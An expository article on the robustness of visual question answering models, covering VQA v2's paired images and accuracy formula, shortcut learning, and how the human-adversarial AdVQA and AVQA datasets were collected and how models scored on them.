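# Robustness of visual question answering models to adversarial questions, multimodal shortcuts and rephrasings

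## Visual question answering, its scoring and three tests of robustness

Visual question answering (VQA) is an artificial intelligence task in which a program receives an image and a question about it in everyday language, and has to return an answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) put the task in its open-ended form in *VQA*, letting people ask anything about a picture, and released a large dataset for it. Some of the dataset's questions require little more than recognising an object ("What color is the cat?"). Others require counting, or knowledge from outside the picture ("Is this a vegetarian pizza?"). One practical aim is to help people with impaired sight, but researchers also use the task as a general test of whether a program can combine a picture with a sentence.

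*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reported that the best scores on the standard dataset, VQA v2, were approaching the level at which people agree with one another, but that people who talked to the models could see the problem was far from solved. Three test sets published between 2019 and 2021 examine this discrepancy. AdVQA contains questions that people wrote to make a model fail. VQA-CE collects existing questions on which simple rules about words and objects give the wrong answer, and VQA-Rephrasings rewords existing questions. All three build on VQA v2's photographs and scoring method, so this section describes those first.

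### Choosing an answer and generating one

Older VQA models choose an answer from a fixed list. One component turns the image into a set of numbers, another does the same for the question, and a third merges the two. A classifier then gives every answer on the list a probability, and the model outputs the most probable one. The list holds the most frequent answers in the training data, and the model cannot give a correct answer that is not on it. Agrawal and colleagues used the top 1,000 answers, which covered 82.67% of the answers in their training and validation data. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) uses about 3,000 for VQA v2.

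Current models generate an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the image, the question and the tokens so far. Many are multimodal large language models, which accept images as well as text. *RAMP* (2026) describes these models as a common foundation for visual question answering.

Most models in either group learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a large general collection, such as photographs with captions, on a task other than its final one. In fine-tuning, it trains on a smaller set of examples of the final task, here images with questions and answers. A large generative model can also skip fine-tuning and answer from a written instruction alone. Skipping fine-tuning affects its score, because fine-tuning on VQA v2 also teaches a model the dataset's style of answer.

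### VQA v2 and its paired images

VQA v2 uses 204,721 photographs from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects. According to the VQA project, which created the dataset, it has 1,105,904 questions with ten human answers each. About 443,000 questions are for training, 214,000 for validation (checking models during development) and 453,000 for testing.

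In the 2015 version, a program could do surprisingly well without the photograph. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. This was partly because annotators could see the picture while they wrote the questions, and people rarely ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does. A regularity that makes an answer predictable from the question alone is called a language prior.

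To remedy this, Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph for each question, similar to the first but with a different answer. They used a neural network to find the 24 photographs closest to the original and showed them to a worker along with the question and its answer. The worker picked one for which the question still made sense but the old answer was wrong. For example, "What is the woman doing?" makes no sense if no woman is in view. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph.

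Pairs make the answer more uncertain given the question, P(A | Q). A program that ignores the picture gives the same answer to both members of a pair, so it must get one of them wrong. Balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not have been enough, because "yes" and "no" could be equally common overall while the answer to "Is there a clock" was still "yes" 98% of the time, as it was in the 2015 data.

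The pairing is incomplete. Workers found no suitable partner photograph for 22% of the questions, often because the object was small or the alternative was rare, such as a banana that is not yellow. In about 9% of cases, the ten new annotators still settled on the original answer. The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the training and test portions also have similar answer distributions, since both follow COCO's division of its photographs. A model can therefore improve its test score by using shortcuts it learned in training. Pairing also does little to prevent crude visual shortcuts. If one photograph shows a tennis racket and its partner shows a baseball bat, a model can tell "tennis" from "baseball" just by detecting the racket.

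### VQA accuracy

The standard score compares a model's answer with those of the ten annotators. If *n* of them gave exactly that answer, the basic formula is

accuracy = min(*n* / 3, 1).

Three matches earn full credit, two earn two thirds and one earns a third. To compute the published score, the scoring program leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn, applies this formula to the remaining nine and averages the ten results. This puts models on the same footing as a human annotator, who can only be compared with the other nine. *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) lists the resulting scores as 30% for one match, 60% for two, 90% for three and 100% for four or more. The usual description, that three matches earn full credit, is true only before averaging.

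Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a couch and the question is "What is the cat lying on?". Five annotators write "couch", three "sofa", one "blanket" and one "cushion". A model that answers "sofa" is scored in ten rounds, each of which leaves out a different annotator. In three rounds the omitted annotator wrote "sofa", so two matches remain and the score is 2/3. In the other seven rounds all three matches remain and the score is 1. The average is (3 × 2/3 + 7 × 1) / 10 = 0.9.

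Before comparing, the program tidies both sides. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it puts everything in lower case, removes the articles "a", "an" and "the", turns number words into digits and strips most punctuation. After that, the strings must be identical. With the invented answers above, the scores come out like this:

| Model's output | After tidying | Matching annotators | Score |
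|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | couch | 5 | 100% |
| A couch. | couch | 5 | 100% |
| sofa | sofa | 3 | 90% |
| blanket | blanket | 1 | 30% |
| grey couch | grey couch | 0 | 0% |
| The cat is lying on a couch. | cat is lying on couch | 0 | 0% |

The last two answers are correct, and "grey couch" is more informative than "couch", but both get nothing.

This rule was a sensible choice in 2015. Agrawal and colleagues had asked annotators for a brief phrase rather than a sentence, and 89.32% of the answers were single words. They rejected softer measures based on word similarity because these tend to group words like "left" and "right", which a VQA score must distinguish. Even so, people scored only 83.30% under this rule on the photographs of the 2015 dataset. They scored above 95% on yes/no questions but much lower on the rest, where people can word the same answer differently, such as "happy" and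 "joyful". The rule can also reward contradictory answers. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey, points out that both "yes" and "no" would earn full credit on more than 13% of the yes/no questions in that dataset.

Generative models made the exact-match rule a bigger problem. In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) manually reviewed 400 answers that had scored below 0.5 although at least four of five human judges accepted them. In about 34% of cases, the question had several good answers ("What are the sticks for?" could get "balance" or "pushing"). About 28% of the answers were more or less detailed than the references, or wordier or terser, and 21% used a synonym. In about 8% of cases, the human judges were mistaken. These percentages don't measure how often the rule wrongly rejects answers.

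Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, estimated how often official scoring marks acceptable answers as errors on six other benchmarks, which ask about text, documents and charts. They had a language model re-mark the answers scored as errors and checked a sample of its verdicts against human ones. On a benchmark of text in photographs, 28–48% of these answers were acceptable, depending on the model under test. On machine-written chart questions, most of which have numbers for answers, the share was 0–4%. None of the six is VQA v2, so the rates do not carry over directly, but the pattern probably does, since a yes/no or counting question leaves little room for a differently worded correct answer. These scoring errors occurred even though Ye and colleagues had told every model to reply with a single word or phrase. Harmless changes to the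 instruction also flipped the marks on 6–23% of the questions.

A looser rule gives credit if the reference answer appears anywhere in the output. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes it as the more practical choice for wordy models. It would accept "The cat is lying on a couch", which exact matching rejects, but it would also accept "The cat is not on the couch". Mañas and colleagues instead have a language model rate each answer against the references, and its ratings agree with human judgement more closely than VQA accuracy does. However, scores from different rules are not directly comparable, and most published results on the three robustness tests use exact matching. When a classifier fine-tuned on VQA v2 beats a generative model that was only given an instruction, some of the gap may be due to answer format.

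### Distribution shift and shortcuts

A clean benchmark, such as VQA v2's own test questions, is a test set from the same distribution as the training data. Both come from the same sources and are collected and sampled in the same way. A distribution shift is a difference between the training and test distributions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two common forms. In domain generalization, the test data come from places absent from training, such as a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, every kind of test example also occurs in training, and only the proportions change. VQA-CE is close to the second form because it keeps some of VQA v2's validation questions and drops the others. AdVQA and VQA-Rephrasings contain questions that new annotators wrote under new instructions. Koh and colleagues also warn that robustness to one shift need not carry over to another,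 which is a reason to look at the three tests separately before drawing any general conclusion.

A model can do well on a clean benchmark and badly after a shift in the data if it has learned a shortcut, a statistical regularity that often gives the right answer without the reasoning the question requires. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes changed places it could do no better than guess, because it had learned to rely on position. No test with the original arrangement could have revealed this, since shape and position give the same answer in every such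 picture.

VQA v2 also lets models use shortcuts. A language prior is a shortcut that uses only the question. For example, a model might answer "blue" to any question about the colour of the sky, which would be wrong for a photograph of a sunset. A multimodal shortcut combines words in the question with objects in the image. Dancette and colleagues give the example of a rule that answers "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. The rule is nearly always right on VQA v2, but it fails on a photograph with a racket in it and the question "What sport field is in the background?", to which the answer is soccer. A test aimed only at language priors would miss this shortcut because it depends on the image. VQA-CP, an earlier re-split of the data that changes the usual answers between training and test, has this limitation.

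### Ordinary questions about unaltered photographs

Elsewhere in this field, "adversarial" usually refers to attacks on a model. In the best-known attacks, a program computes tiny changes to an image's pixels that make the model give a different answer. The altered images in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) are hard to tell from the originals by eye. The approach still works on recent models. In *When Surfaces Lie* (2026), a perturbation caused a model to output the claim that a parked fighter jet had its engines running. Such attacks matter for security, but they require somebody to tamper with the image.

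The three tests use unaltered COCO photographs and questions that a person wrote and other people could answer. Failure on them is therefore relevant to normal use, where different users will phrase the same query differently, as Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) observe in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*.

The cause of a wrong answer is easier to identify when a test holds more constant. VQA-Rephrasings holds the most constant. Each of its 40,504 questions comes with three human rewordings, and a second group of annotators checked that the meaning was unchanged, so if a model answers one wording correctly and another incorrectly, the wording is probably the cause. An error on VQA-CE probably comes from relying on a shortcut, though questions that break common patterns may also be harder for other reasons. An error on AdVQA could have almost any cause, such as small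 print in the photograph, a difficult count or an unusual request.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Images | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdVQA | The questions: people wrote new ones to make a strong model fail | The source of the photographs, and the scoring against ten human answers | COCO photographs from its 2017 validation and 2015 test sets | The model lacks some ability that VQA v2 seldom demands; the score alone does not identify which |
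| VQA-CE | The selection: only questions on which simple word-and-object rules give a wrong answer | Each image, question and set of human answers, exactly as in VQA v2 | COCO photographs from the VQA v2 validation set | The model probably relies on words and objects that often occur together with an answer |
| VQA-Rephrasings | The wording of the question | The image, the meaning of the question and the intended answer | 40,504 COCO photographs from the VQA v2 validation set | The model's answer depends on phrasing as well as on meaning |

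## Questions people wrote to fool a model: AdVQA and AVQA

The instructions for the original VQA dataset told workers to ask something that a smart robot probably could not answer, but workers had no model to test their questions on. For AdVQA, Sheng and colleagues immediately showed workers a strong model's answer to each question, so they could try again if the model had answered correctly.

### Collecting AdVQA in three stages

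The model was MoViE+MCAN, which won the 2020 VQA Challenge and scores 73.58% on VQA v2. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote questions about COCO photographs that the model had not trained on, and could use a magnifier to see small details. A worker finished with a photograph after the model gave one wrong answer or after ten questions, and could skip it after the model answered three questions correctly.

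Sheng and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States with an approval rate above 98%, and required them to study examples and pass a quiz. Workers earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model, but only if other people confirmed that it had, so they gained nothing by falsely claiming that the model had failed.

In the second stage, confirmation, two other workers saw the photograph, the question and the model's answer. They judged whether the answer was wrong and whether the question was valid, meaning that the image was both necessary and sufficient for answering it. "What is the capital of USA?" is invalid because nobody needs a picture to answer it. "What is the person doing?" is invalid if the picture shows several people doing different things. A third worker settled disagreements.

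In the third stage, ten people answered each remaining question under instructions similar to VQA v2's, so the same scoring formula applies. They could also choose "unanswerable", which caught some of the remaining ambiguous questions. To find careless workers, the researchers mixed in questions with known answers and excluded anyone who failed three times.

| Stage | Questions | Share of all questions tried |
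|---|---|---|
| Workers put the question to the model | 208,932 | 100% |
| The writer reported a wrong answer | 85,537 | 40.94% |
| Other workers confirmed it | 75,571 | 36.17% |
| Researchers kept the question | 46,807 | 22.4% |

Random sampling in the last step evened out how much each worker contributed and left 10,000 validation questions, two per photograph, and 36,807 test questions, one per photograph. The June 2021 preprint describes an earlier set of 28,522 questions on which most models scored differently, so figures from the two versions are not directly comparable.

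Sheng and colleagues report that a confirmed success took an average of 5.33 tries (the median was 4) and about 203 seconds. Dividing all the questions tried by the confirmed successes gives 2.8, so the two figures must be based on different ways of counting tries. By either count, the model was easy to fool. For comparison, the confirmed error rate was 9.52% in Adversarial NLI, a text dataset that people wrote in a similar way, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Still, the AdVQA writers, who had a financial incentive to make MoViE+MCAN fail, reported no error on 59% of their questions, and none of those questions are in AdVQA.

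### What the questions ask for

Sheng and colleagues' examples show how AdVQA questions differ from VQA v2's. For one photograph, the VQA v2 question is "How many cats are in the image?", and all three models shown answer correctly. The AdVQA question is "What brand is the tv?". The answer is LG, but one model answers "sony" and the other two "samsung". Another AdVQA question is about the number of cartoon drawings on a cat's tie. There are four, but the models answer 1, 1 and 2.

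The largest change in answer types from VQA v2 to AdVQA is in questions answered with a number, which rise from 12.31% of test questions to 35.73%. Yes/no questions fall from 38.36% to 23.22%, and "other" questions fall from 49.33% to 41.05%. In AdVQA's validation set, 27.92% of the questions begin with "How many", and the most frequent of these are about people, chairs, pillows, or visible ears and fingers. Ears in a photograph are harder to count than cats because they are small and some may be hidden.

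Many other questions depend on reading. "What time is it", "what time is on the clock" and "what does the sign say" are all among the 15 most common validation questions. Sheng and colleagues ran a text-recognition program on the validation photographs, and the words it extracted were enough to answer 11.1% of the questions, allowing for an error of one character. This probably underestimates how many questions require reading, because the program misses some text and some answers depend on text without repeating it.

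The researchers also went through 50 random validation questions by hand and recorded what each answer required, with more than one label allowed:

| Requirement | Questions out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Understanding positions | 17 |
| Reading text | 16 |
| Recognising colours | 10 |
| Recognising a common object | 5 |
| Recognising an uncommon object | 5 |
| Knowledge from outside the image | 5 |
| Common sense | at least 4 |
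| Counting | 1 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. If 27.92% of the questions begin with "How many", a random sample of 50 should include about 14 counting questions and is very unlikely to include only one. Either the sample was not random or the labelling used an unusually narrow definition of counting. The list is good evidence that the questions require a mixture of abilities, but its proportions are unreliable.

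Rare answers are another source of difficulty. According to Sheng and colleagues, 52.6% of AdVQA's answers never occur in VQA v2's training data, but a standard VQA v2 answer list still covers 87.2% of AdVQA's validation questions. Both figures can be true if the first counts each distinct answer once, since most of the unfamiliar answers each belong to only one question. One example is "sanssouci", the name on the side of a boat. Choosing from a fixed list therefore lowers a model's accuracy by at most about 13 points, a small part of its distance from human performance.

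Ambiguity explains even less of AdVQA's difficulty for models. People score 89.01% on its test set, compared with 80.78% on VQA v2's, and at least three annotators gave the same answer for 97.8% of its validation questions, compared with 93.4% in VQA v2. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the questions may be more specific because the writers had to decide clearly whether the model was wrong. The questions are also longer, averaging 8.1 words compared with 6.3 in VQA v2, partly because writers had to single out one person or object among several.

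### How models scored in 2021

Sheng and colleagues tested a range of models. They had trained nearly all of them on VQA v2 and on similar questions from Visual Genome, another collection of annotated photographs. They used AdVQA's validation questions to choose which saved version of each model to test. For comparison, they also tested a model that received only the question, one that received only the image, and two fixed rules.

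| Model or rule | Information it uses | Accuracy on AdVQA test |
|---|---|---|
| People | Image and question | 89.01% |
| M4C, trained on VQA v2 | Image, question and text found in the image | 36.57% |
| M4C, trained on two text-reading datasets | Image, question and text found in the image | 33.84% |
| UniT | Image and question | 32.12% |
| ViLBERT | Image and question | 32.01% |
| VisualBERT | Image and question | 31.96% |
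| Most common answer for each question type | Question type | 31.86% |
| ViLT | Image and question | 31.00% |
| MMBT | Image and question | 30.80% |
| BERT | Question | 30.24% |
| MoViE+MCAN, retrained with a new random seed | Image and question | 30.02% |
| UNITER, large | Image and question | 29.66% |
| VILLA, large | Image and question | 28.59% |
| UNITER, base | Image and question | 27.56% |
| VILLA, base | Image and question | 27.55% |
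| ResNet-152 | Image | 20.59% |
| "No" to every question | Nothing | 16.79% |
| MoViE+MCAN, the copy that workers questioned | Image and question | 13.89% |

The best model scores more than 50 points below people. Excluding the copy that workers questioned, the ten models that use an image and a question but no extracted text all score between 27% and 33%, compared with 49% to 74% on VQA v2.

Sheng and colleagues write that most multimodal models cannot beat BERT or a rule that always gives the most common answer for each question type. In their results, however, five of the ten multimodal models beat BERT and three beat the rule. None of the three leads the rule by more than the standard error, which is about a quarter of a percentage point for a score near 32% on 36,807 test questions. It is safer to say that these models do about as well as a rule that uses neither the image nor the question's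 wording.

The copy in the bottom row scores above zero even though other workers had confirmed that its answers were wrong. This is because the score depends on the ten answers from the third stage, and people sometimes disagree. Asked "How many people can be seen in the room?", five annotators answered 6, three answered 7, one answered 5 and one answered 8. A model that answers 7 gets 90% for this question under the standard formula. On questions where all ten people agreed, Sheng and colleagues found that the copy's accuracy was below 0.2%.

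### Scoring below a constant "no"

The results look strangest on yes/no questions, where several models do worse than a rule that always answers "no".

| Model or rule | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (question only) | 67.25% | 30.27% | 14.39% |
| Most common answer for the type | 65.87% | 35.55% | 8.83% |
| ResNet-152 (image only) | 65.72% | 0.35% | 0.19% |
| M4C, trained on VQA v2 | 64.66% | 38.01% | 21.62% |
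| ViLBERT | 57.09% | 35.19% | 20.00% |
| VisualBERT | 56.77% | 37.06% | 21.23% |
| MoViE+MCAN, retrained | 50.42% | 34.53% | 19.26% |

These figures are useful for comparing question types, but their exact values are less reliable. Sheng and colleagues do not say which split the figures come from, and VisualBERT's row averages about 35% when weighted by question type, compared with 31.96% in the main results.

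The way questions were selected for the dataset explains much of this. A yes/no question has two plausible answers, and it entered AdVQA only if MoViE+MCAN gave the wrong one. Since "no" is right about two thirds of the time, MoViE+MCAN must have said "yes" to roughly two thirds of these questions. Other models trained on the same data probably lean towards "yes" on similar questions, and because of the selection, that answer is usually wrong in AdVQA.

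The fixed rule also has information that the models lack. Sheng and colleagues chose its answers ("no", "2" and "unanswerable") because they were the most common in AdVQA's validation set, and the rule is given the type of each question. The models learned their answer frequencies from VQA v2. A model that scores 57% where a constant "no" scores 66% may therefore still get something from the picture, but on these questions that helps less than knowing how often the answer is "no".

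ResNet-152, an extreme case, does not take the question as input. It scores almost zero on number and "other" answers, so it must be answering "no" to nearly everything.

Sheng and colleagues found that BERT answers "no" to 66.6% of the yes/no questions, compared with 54.1% for VisualBERT. A model that said "no" that often but at random would score only about 55%, so BERT's score of 67.25% suggests that the wording of the questions reveals some of the answers. On other questions, BERT gives stock answers, mostly "stop" when asked about written text, "new york" when asked about cities, and "tennis racket" when asked what somebody is holding. Sheng and colleagues think it probably learned these answers from its large pretraining corpus. That is plausible for "new york", but "tennis racket" seems more likely to come from VQA v2, where tennis is very common.

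Number questions show no such reversal. Always answering "2" scores 35.55%, and the models that use images score within about three points of that, above or below. On "other" questions, these models score more than twice as much as the fixed rule, even though "unanswerable" is not on their list of answers. Access to the image helps most clearly here, although the models still score only about 20%.

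### Reading text, adversarial training and fine-tuning

M4C has the best score, at 36.57%. Sheng and colleagues attribute its lead to its input, which includes the words that a text-recognition program finds in the photograph. They note that M4C is smaller than several models that beat it on VQA v2. Their explanation fits the many questions about signs, clocks and brands, and also the result for the M4C trained only on text-reading datasets, which scores 33.84% on AdVQA but only 32.89% on VQA v2.

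The scores by question type fit the reading explanation less well. M4C leads VisualBERT by 7.89 points on yes/no questions, but by only 0.95 on number questions and 0.39 on "other" questions, which include most of those answered with written words. Yes/no questions can involve text, but a weaker tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same pattern. Sheng and colleagues do not report running M4C without the extracted text, which would be a direct test. Reading probably helps, but it is unclear how much of the lead it accounts for.

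Adversarial training did not improve accuracy on the human-written questions in AdVQA. VILLA is UNITER with this kind of training, in which the training program repeatedly adds small, harmful changes to the numbers that represent the image and the words, and the model learns to answer correctly despite them. Small changes to familiar questions don't teach a model skills such as counting ears or reading a clock. On AdVQA, the base version of VILLA scores 27.55% and the base version of UNITER 27.56%. The large versions score 28.59% and 29.66%.

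Sheng and colleagues improved two models' scores by fine-tuning them further on AdVQA's 10,000 validation questions. VisualBERT rose from 31.96% to 39.49% on the test set and ViLBERT from 32.01% to 38.11%. Both overtook M4C without using any extracted text. The researchers take the gain as a sign that VQA v2 and AdVQA have different distributions, which is surely right, but it doesn't show what the models learned. They may have become better at counting or learned that "no" is the usual answer to a yes/no question in AdVQA. These explanations would produce different gains by question type, but Sheng and colleagues give only the totals. Even after the extra training, VisualBERT remained almost 50 points behind people.

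### AVQA: three rounds against retrained models

The people who wrote AdVQA's questions tried to fool a single fixed model, whereas Li, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial VQA*, retrained their models between rounds of attack. Their dataset, AVQA, came out in the same year as AdVQA but is a separate collection, with 243,000 questions on 37,900 images. The images come from Conceptual Captions (images from the web), Fakeddit (images that users posted online) and VCR (frames from films), and none come from COCO.

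Li and colleagues used three models, LXMERT and two sizes of UNITER, and picked one at random to answer each question, to keep writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model. A writer had up to five tries per image and marked each of the model's answers as definitely correct, definitely wrong or uncertain. If the writer marked an answer definitely wrong, the writer supplied the right one and nine other people answered the question. If more than three of the nine agreed with the model, Li and colleagues no longer counted the question as having fooled it, and kept the question only if its image belonged to the training set. They discarded questions on which the people's answers disagreed.

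After each round, the researchers added the new training questions to the models' training data and had people attack the retrained models.

| Round | Images | Training data of the attacked models | Confirmed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web images | VQA v2 and Visual Genome | 35.2% |
| 2 | New web images | The same, plus round 1 | 49.0% |
| 3 | Web images, user posts and film frames | The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 34.4% |

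The error rate rose by almost 14 points in round 2, which suggests that retraining had not made the models much harder to fool. Workers also became faster, taking 71 seconds per confirmed success in round 1 and 54 in round 2. The average number of tries stayed at about 1.6 throughout. The error rate fell in round 3, but this is weak evidence of better models because the images also changed. Li and colleagues suspect that the film frames were easier, since they mostly show people, as many COCO photographs do.

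The workers seem to have learned where the models were weak. Li and colleagues hand-labelled 300 questions from each round and found that the share of counting questions rose from 23.3% in round 1 to 30.0% in round 2 and 35.3% in round 3. Questions about relations between objects rose from 8.3% to 27.7% and then 28.3%, and questions requiring common sense rose from 17.3% in round 1 to 25.0% in round 3. Later questions also tended to ask about smaller or partly hidden objects. Questions that required reading text peaked at 22.7% in round 2, when more of the images contained text. Counting and text reading were also prominent in AdVQA, which used different images and a different model, so these weaknesses were probably common to VQA models of the time.

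Li and colleagues compared the human writers with three programs that attack a model by rewording existing questions. Textfooler, which swaps words for synonyms, caused an error in only 1.4% of cases and took 39.5 tries on average. The second program, which translates a question into another language and back, caused an error in 11.6% of cases. The third reached 88.6%, but it only works on questions of more than ten words, so it could not be used on 94.8% of the questions. People succeeded on 38.1% of their questions across the three rounds. The programs also made mistakes that a person would notice, such as replacing "window" with "skylights", which changes what the question is about.

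AVQA has about 142,100 questions for training, 8,700 for validation and 26,400 for testing. The validation and test sets contain only questions confirmed to have fooled a model. About half of the training questions are failed attacks, most of which a model had answered correctly in the writer's judgement. Li and colleagues estimated that people score 78.15% on the test set by comparing one person's answer to each question with nine other people's answers.

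### Whether training on AVQA helped

With a large training set, researchers can test whether training on adversarial questions protects a model from new ones. The results for the base version of UNITER are typical. All scores are on test questions.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All of AVQA | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 and Visual Genome | 17.91% | 18.55% | 20.17% | 18.81% | 72.70% |
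| Plus round 1 | 22.94% | 17.36% | 20.61% | 20.47% | 72.98% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 24.76% | 23.86% | 18.73% | 22.62% | 72.75% |
| Plus all three rounds | 24.93% | 23.92% | 23.27% | 24.10% | 72.66% |

Training on all the data raised UNITER's accuracy on AVQA by 5.3 points with almost no loss of accuracy on VQA v2, but left it 54 points below human accuracy on AVQA. The large version of UNITER did little better, at 24.78%.

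The gains were also largely limited to the round that supplied the training data. Training on round 1 data raised the score on round 1 by five points but slightly lowered it on round 2. Adding round 2 data raised the score on round 2 by 6.5 points but lowered it on round 3. This is partly due to the method, because writers in round 2 were attacking models trained on round 1, so such a model is bound to do badly on the questions they kept.

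BUTD and ClipBERT offer a fairer check because nobody attacked them. BUTD is an older model without large-scale pretraining on images and text, and ClipBERT represents images differently from the attacked models. Li and colleagues found that training on rounds 1 and 2 raised accuracy on round 3 from 21.10% to 21.60% for BUTD and from 23.16% to 23.37% for ClipBERT. So even without the selection effect, training on earlier attacks barely improved accuracy on new ones. Adding round 3 to the training data brought BUTD to 23.61% and ClipBERT to 24.87%.

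Training did carry over to new kinds of images within the same round. Li and colleagues trained UNITER on the earlier rounds and the round 3 questions about web images, then tested it on the other round 3 images. Compared with training on VQA v2 and Visual Genome alone, its score rose from 19.59% to 22.56% on user posts and from 23.34% to 27.43% on film frames.

Some of the improvement does not come from better use of the images. Li and colleagues trained another version of UNITER with the image information set to zero, so it had only the question to work from. When they replaced the VQA v2 and Visual Genome training data with AVQA, this version gained 2.55 points on round 1, 4.46 on round 2 and 1.57 on round 3. The version with images gained 7.75, 6.36 and 4.58. A model that could learn only which answers tend to go with which questions therefore achieved from about a third to 70% of the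 gain, depending on the round. Training on AVQA alone also reduced the VQA v2 score of the version with images from 72.70% to 59.99%.

Adding the failed attacks to the training data helped little, although it nearly doubled the amount of data. On the validation questions, it raised UNITER's score by 1.2 points in round 1 and 0.75 in round 3, and made no difference in round 2. Training on more questions of a kind that the model already answers correctly is apparently not much use.

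Adversarial training did slightly better on AVQA than on AdVQA. The base version of VILLA scored 19.68% without AVQA training data and 26.08% with all of it, compared with 18.81% and 24.10% for UNITER. The large version of VILLA was level with UNITER before training on AVQA and half a point ahead afterwards. Li and colleagues argue that the effect is small because VILLA's perturbations hardly change which types of question or object appear in the training data, whereas AVQA is difficult because it requires counting, reasoning and recognition.

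They also tried a method meant to reduce language priors, which sometimes pairs a question with a random image and discourages the model from still giving the usual answer. The method had raised BUTD's score on VQA-CP from 40.62% to 43.96%, but on AVQA's validation questions it lowered BUTD's score from 23.91% to 23.79% and UNITER's from 25.04% to 24.70%. A change in answer frequencies is therefore unlikely to be the main reason models fail on AVQA.

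Training on AVQA brought small improvements on other robustness tests. UNITER's accuracy on VQA-Rephrasings rose from 64.56% to 65.42%, and its score on a test that pairs reasoning questions with simpler questions about the same image rose from 56.80% to 57.93%. Li and colleagues suggest that AVQA's more varied phrasing explains the gain on reworded questions.

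## What accuracy on questions selected against one model measures

AdVQA and the test set of AVQA contain only questions that a model in the loop answered wrongly. A score on such a set is a conditional accuracy, the share of questions that a model *g* answers correctly among those that the attacked model *f* got wrong. It depends on how accurate *g* is and on how often *g* and *f* fail on the same questions.

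### Deriving the conditional accuracy

Suppose both models answer the same pool of questions, and each answer is simply right or wrong. To find the questions that only *g* gets right, take all the questions *g* gets right and subtract those that both get right. Selection keeps the questions that *f* gets wrong, which make up 1 − (accuracy of *f*) of the pool. Dividing one by the other gives

P(*g* right | *f* wrong) = (accuracy of *g* − P(both right)) / (1 − accuracy of *f*).

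Now let both models score 70% on a pool of 100 questions. The adversarial set consists of the 30 questions that *f* misses.

| Relation between the errors | Both right | Only *g* right | Score of *g* on the 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same question | 40 | 30 | 100% |
| Independent | 49 | 21 | 70% |
| Mostly shared | 61 | 9 | 30% |
| Identical | 70 | 0 | 0% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but *g* can score anything from 0% to 100%, while *f* always scores 0%.

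Independent errors are unlikely in practice because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both models always answer the easier half of the pool correctly, and each has an independent 40% chance of answering any question in the harder half correctly. Both still score 70%, but they are now right together on 58% of the questions, and *g* scores only 40% on the adversarial set. The models have no particular flaw in common. *g* does worse because every question *f* gets wrong comes from the harder half. A lower score for *g* on the selected questions than on the whole pool is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a shared defect.

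### Harder questions before any selection

AdVQA's questions were selected from the 208,932 new questions that workers tried on MoViE+MCAN, not from VQA v2, so the accuracies in the formula would have to come from that pool. The pool was probably harder than VQA v2 even before selection. Other workers confirmed that MoViE+MCAN got 36.17% of its questions wrong, whereas the model loses only 26.42% of the available credit on VQA v2, partly for answers a person would accept. Sheng and colleagues report no other model's accuracy on the whole pool, so their results do not separate the effect of workers writing harder questions from the effect of selecting the ones MoViE+MCAN got wrong.

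An experiment on text does separate them. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, had workers write questions about short Wikipedia passages, with a phrase from the passage as the answer. They randomly assigned some workers to write ordinary questions and others to write questions that would fool a model, either BERT or ELECTRA, with a bonus for each success. They then tested RoBERTa, which no worker had tried to fool and which was about as accurate as BERT on existing questions.

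| Test questions | Share that RoBERTa answered exactly |
|---|---|
| Existing questions | 73.5% |
| New, written without a model | 32.7% |
| New, written to fool BERT, successful or not | 28.6% |
| New, written to fool BERT and successful | 7.3% |

The three new sets use the same passages and the same number of questions per passage. RoBERTa scored about 4 points lower when writers tried to fool BERT, and another 21 points lower on only the questions that succeeded. New writers probably account for much of the biggest drop, 41 points, which did not come from the incentive to fool a model. The passages may also have been harder than average, since Kaushik and colleagues used only those on which at least one question had fooled BERT.

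AdVQA also used new writers and new instructions, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy from VQA v2. A control group writing questions about the same photographs, without a model to fool, would have shown how much of the drop came from these changes.

### The same architecture with another seed

Sheng and colleagues also tested MoViE+MCAN after retraining it with a different random seed. The original model, which workers questioned while writing AdVQA, scored 13.89% on that dataset. The retrained version scored 30.02%, despite doing almost four points worse on VQA v2 (69.81% compared with 73.58%). In the preprint, which used an earlier set of questions, the AdVQA scores were 10.33% and 26.64%.

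The researchers offer two explanations. The workers may have fitted their questions to the quirks of the one trained copy they were trying to fool. Or the comparison may be uneven, because the researchers used AdVQA's validation questions to choose which saved version of every other model to test, but could not do this for that copy.

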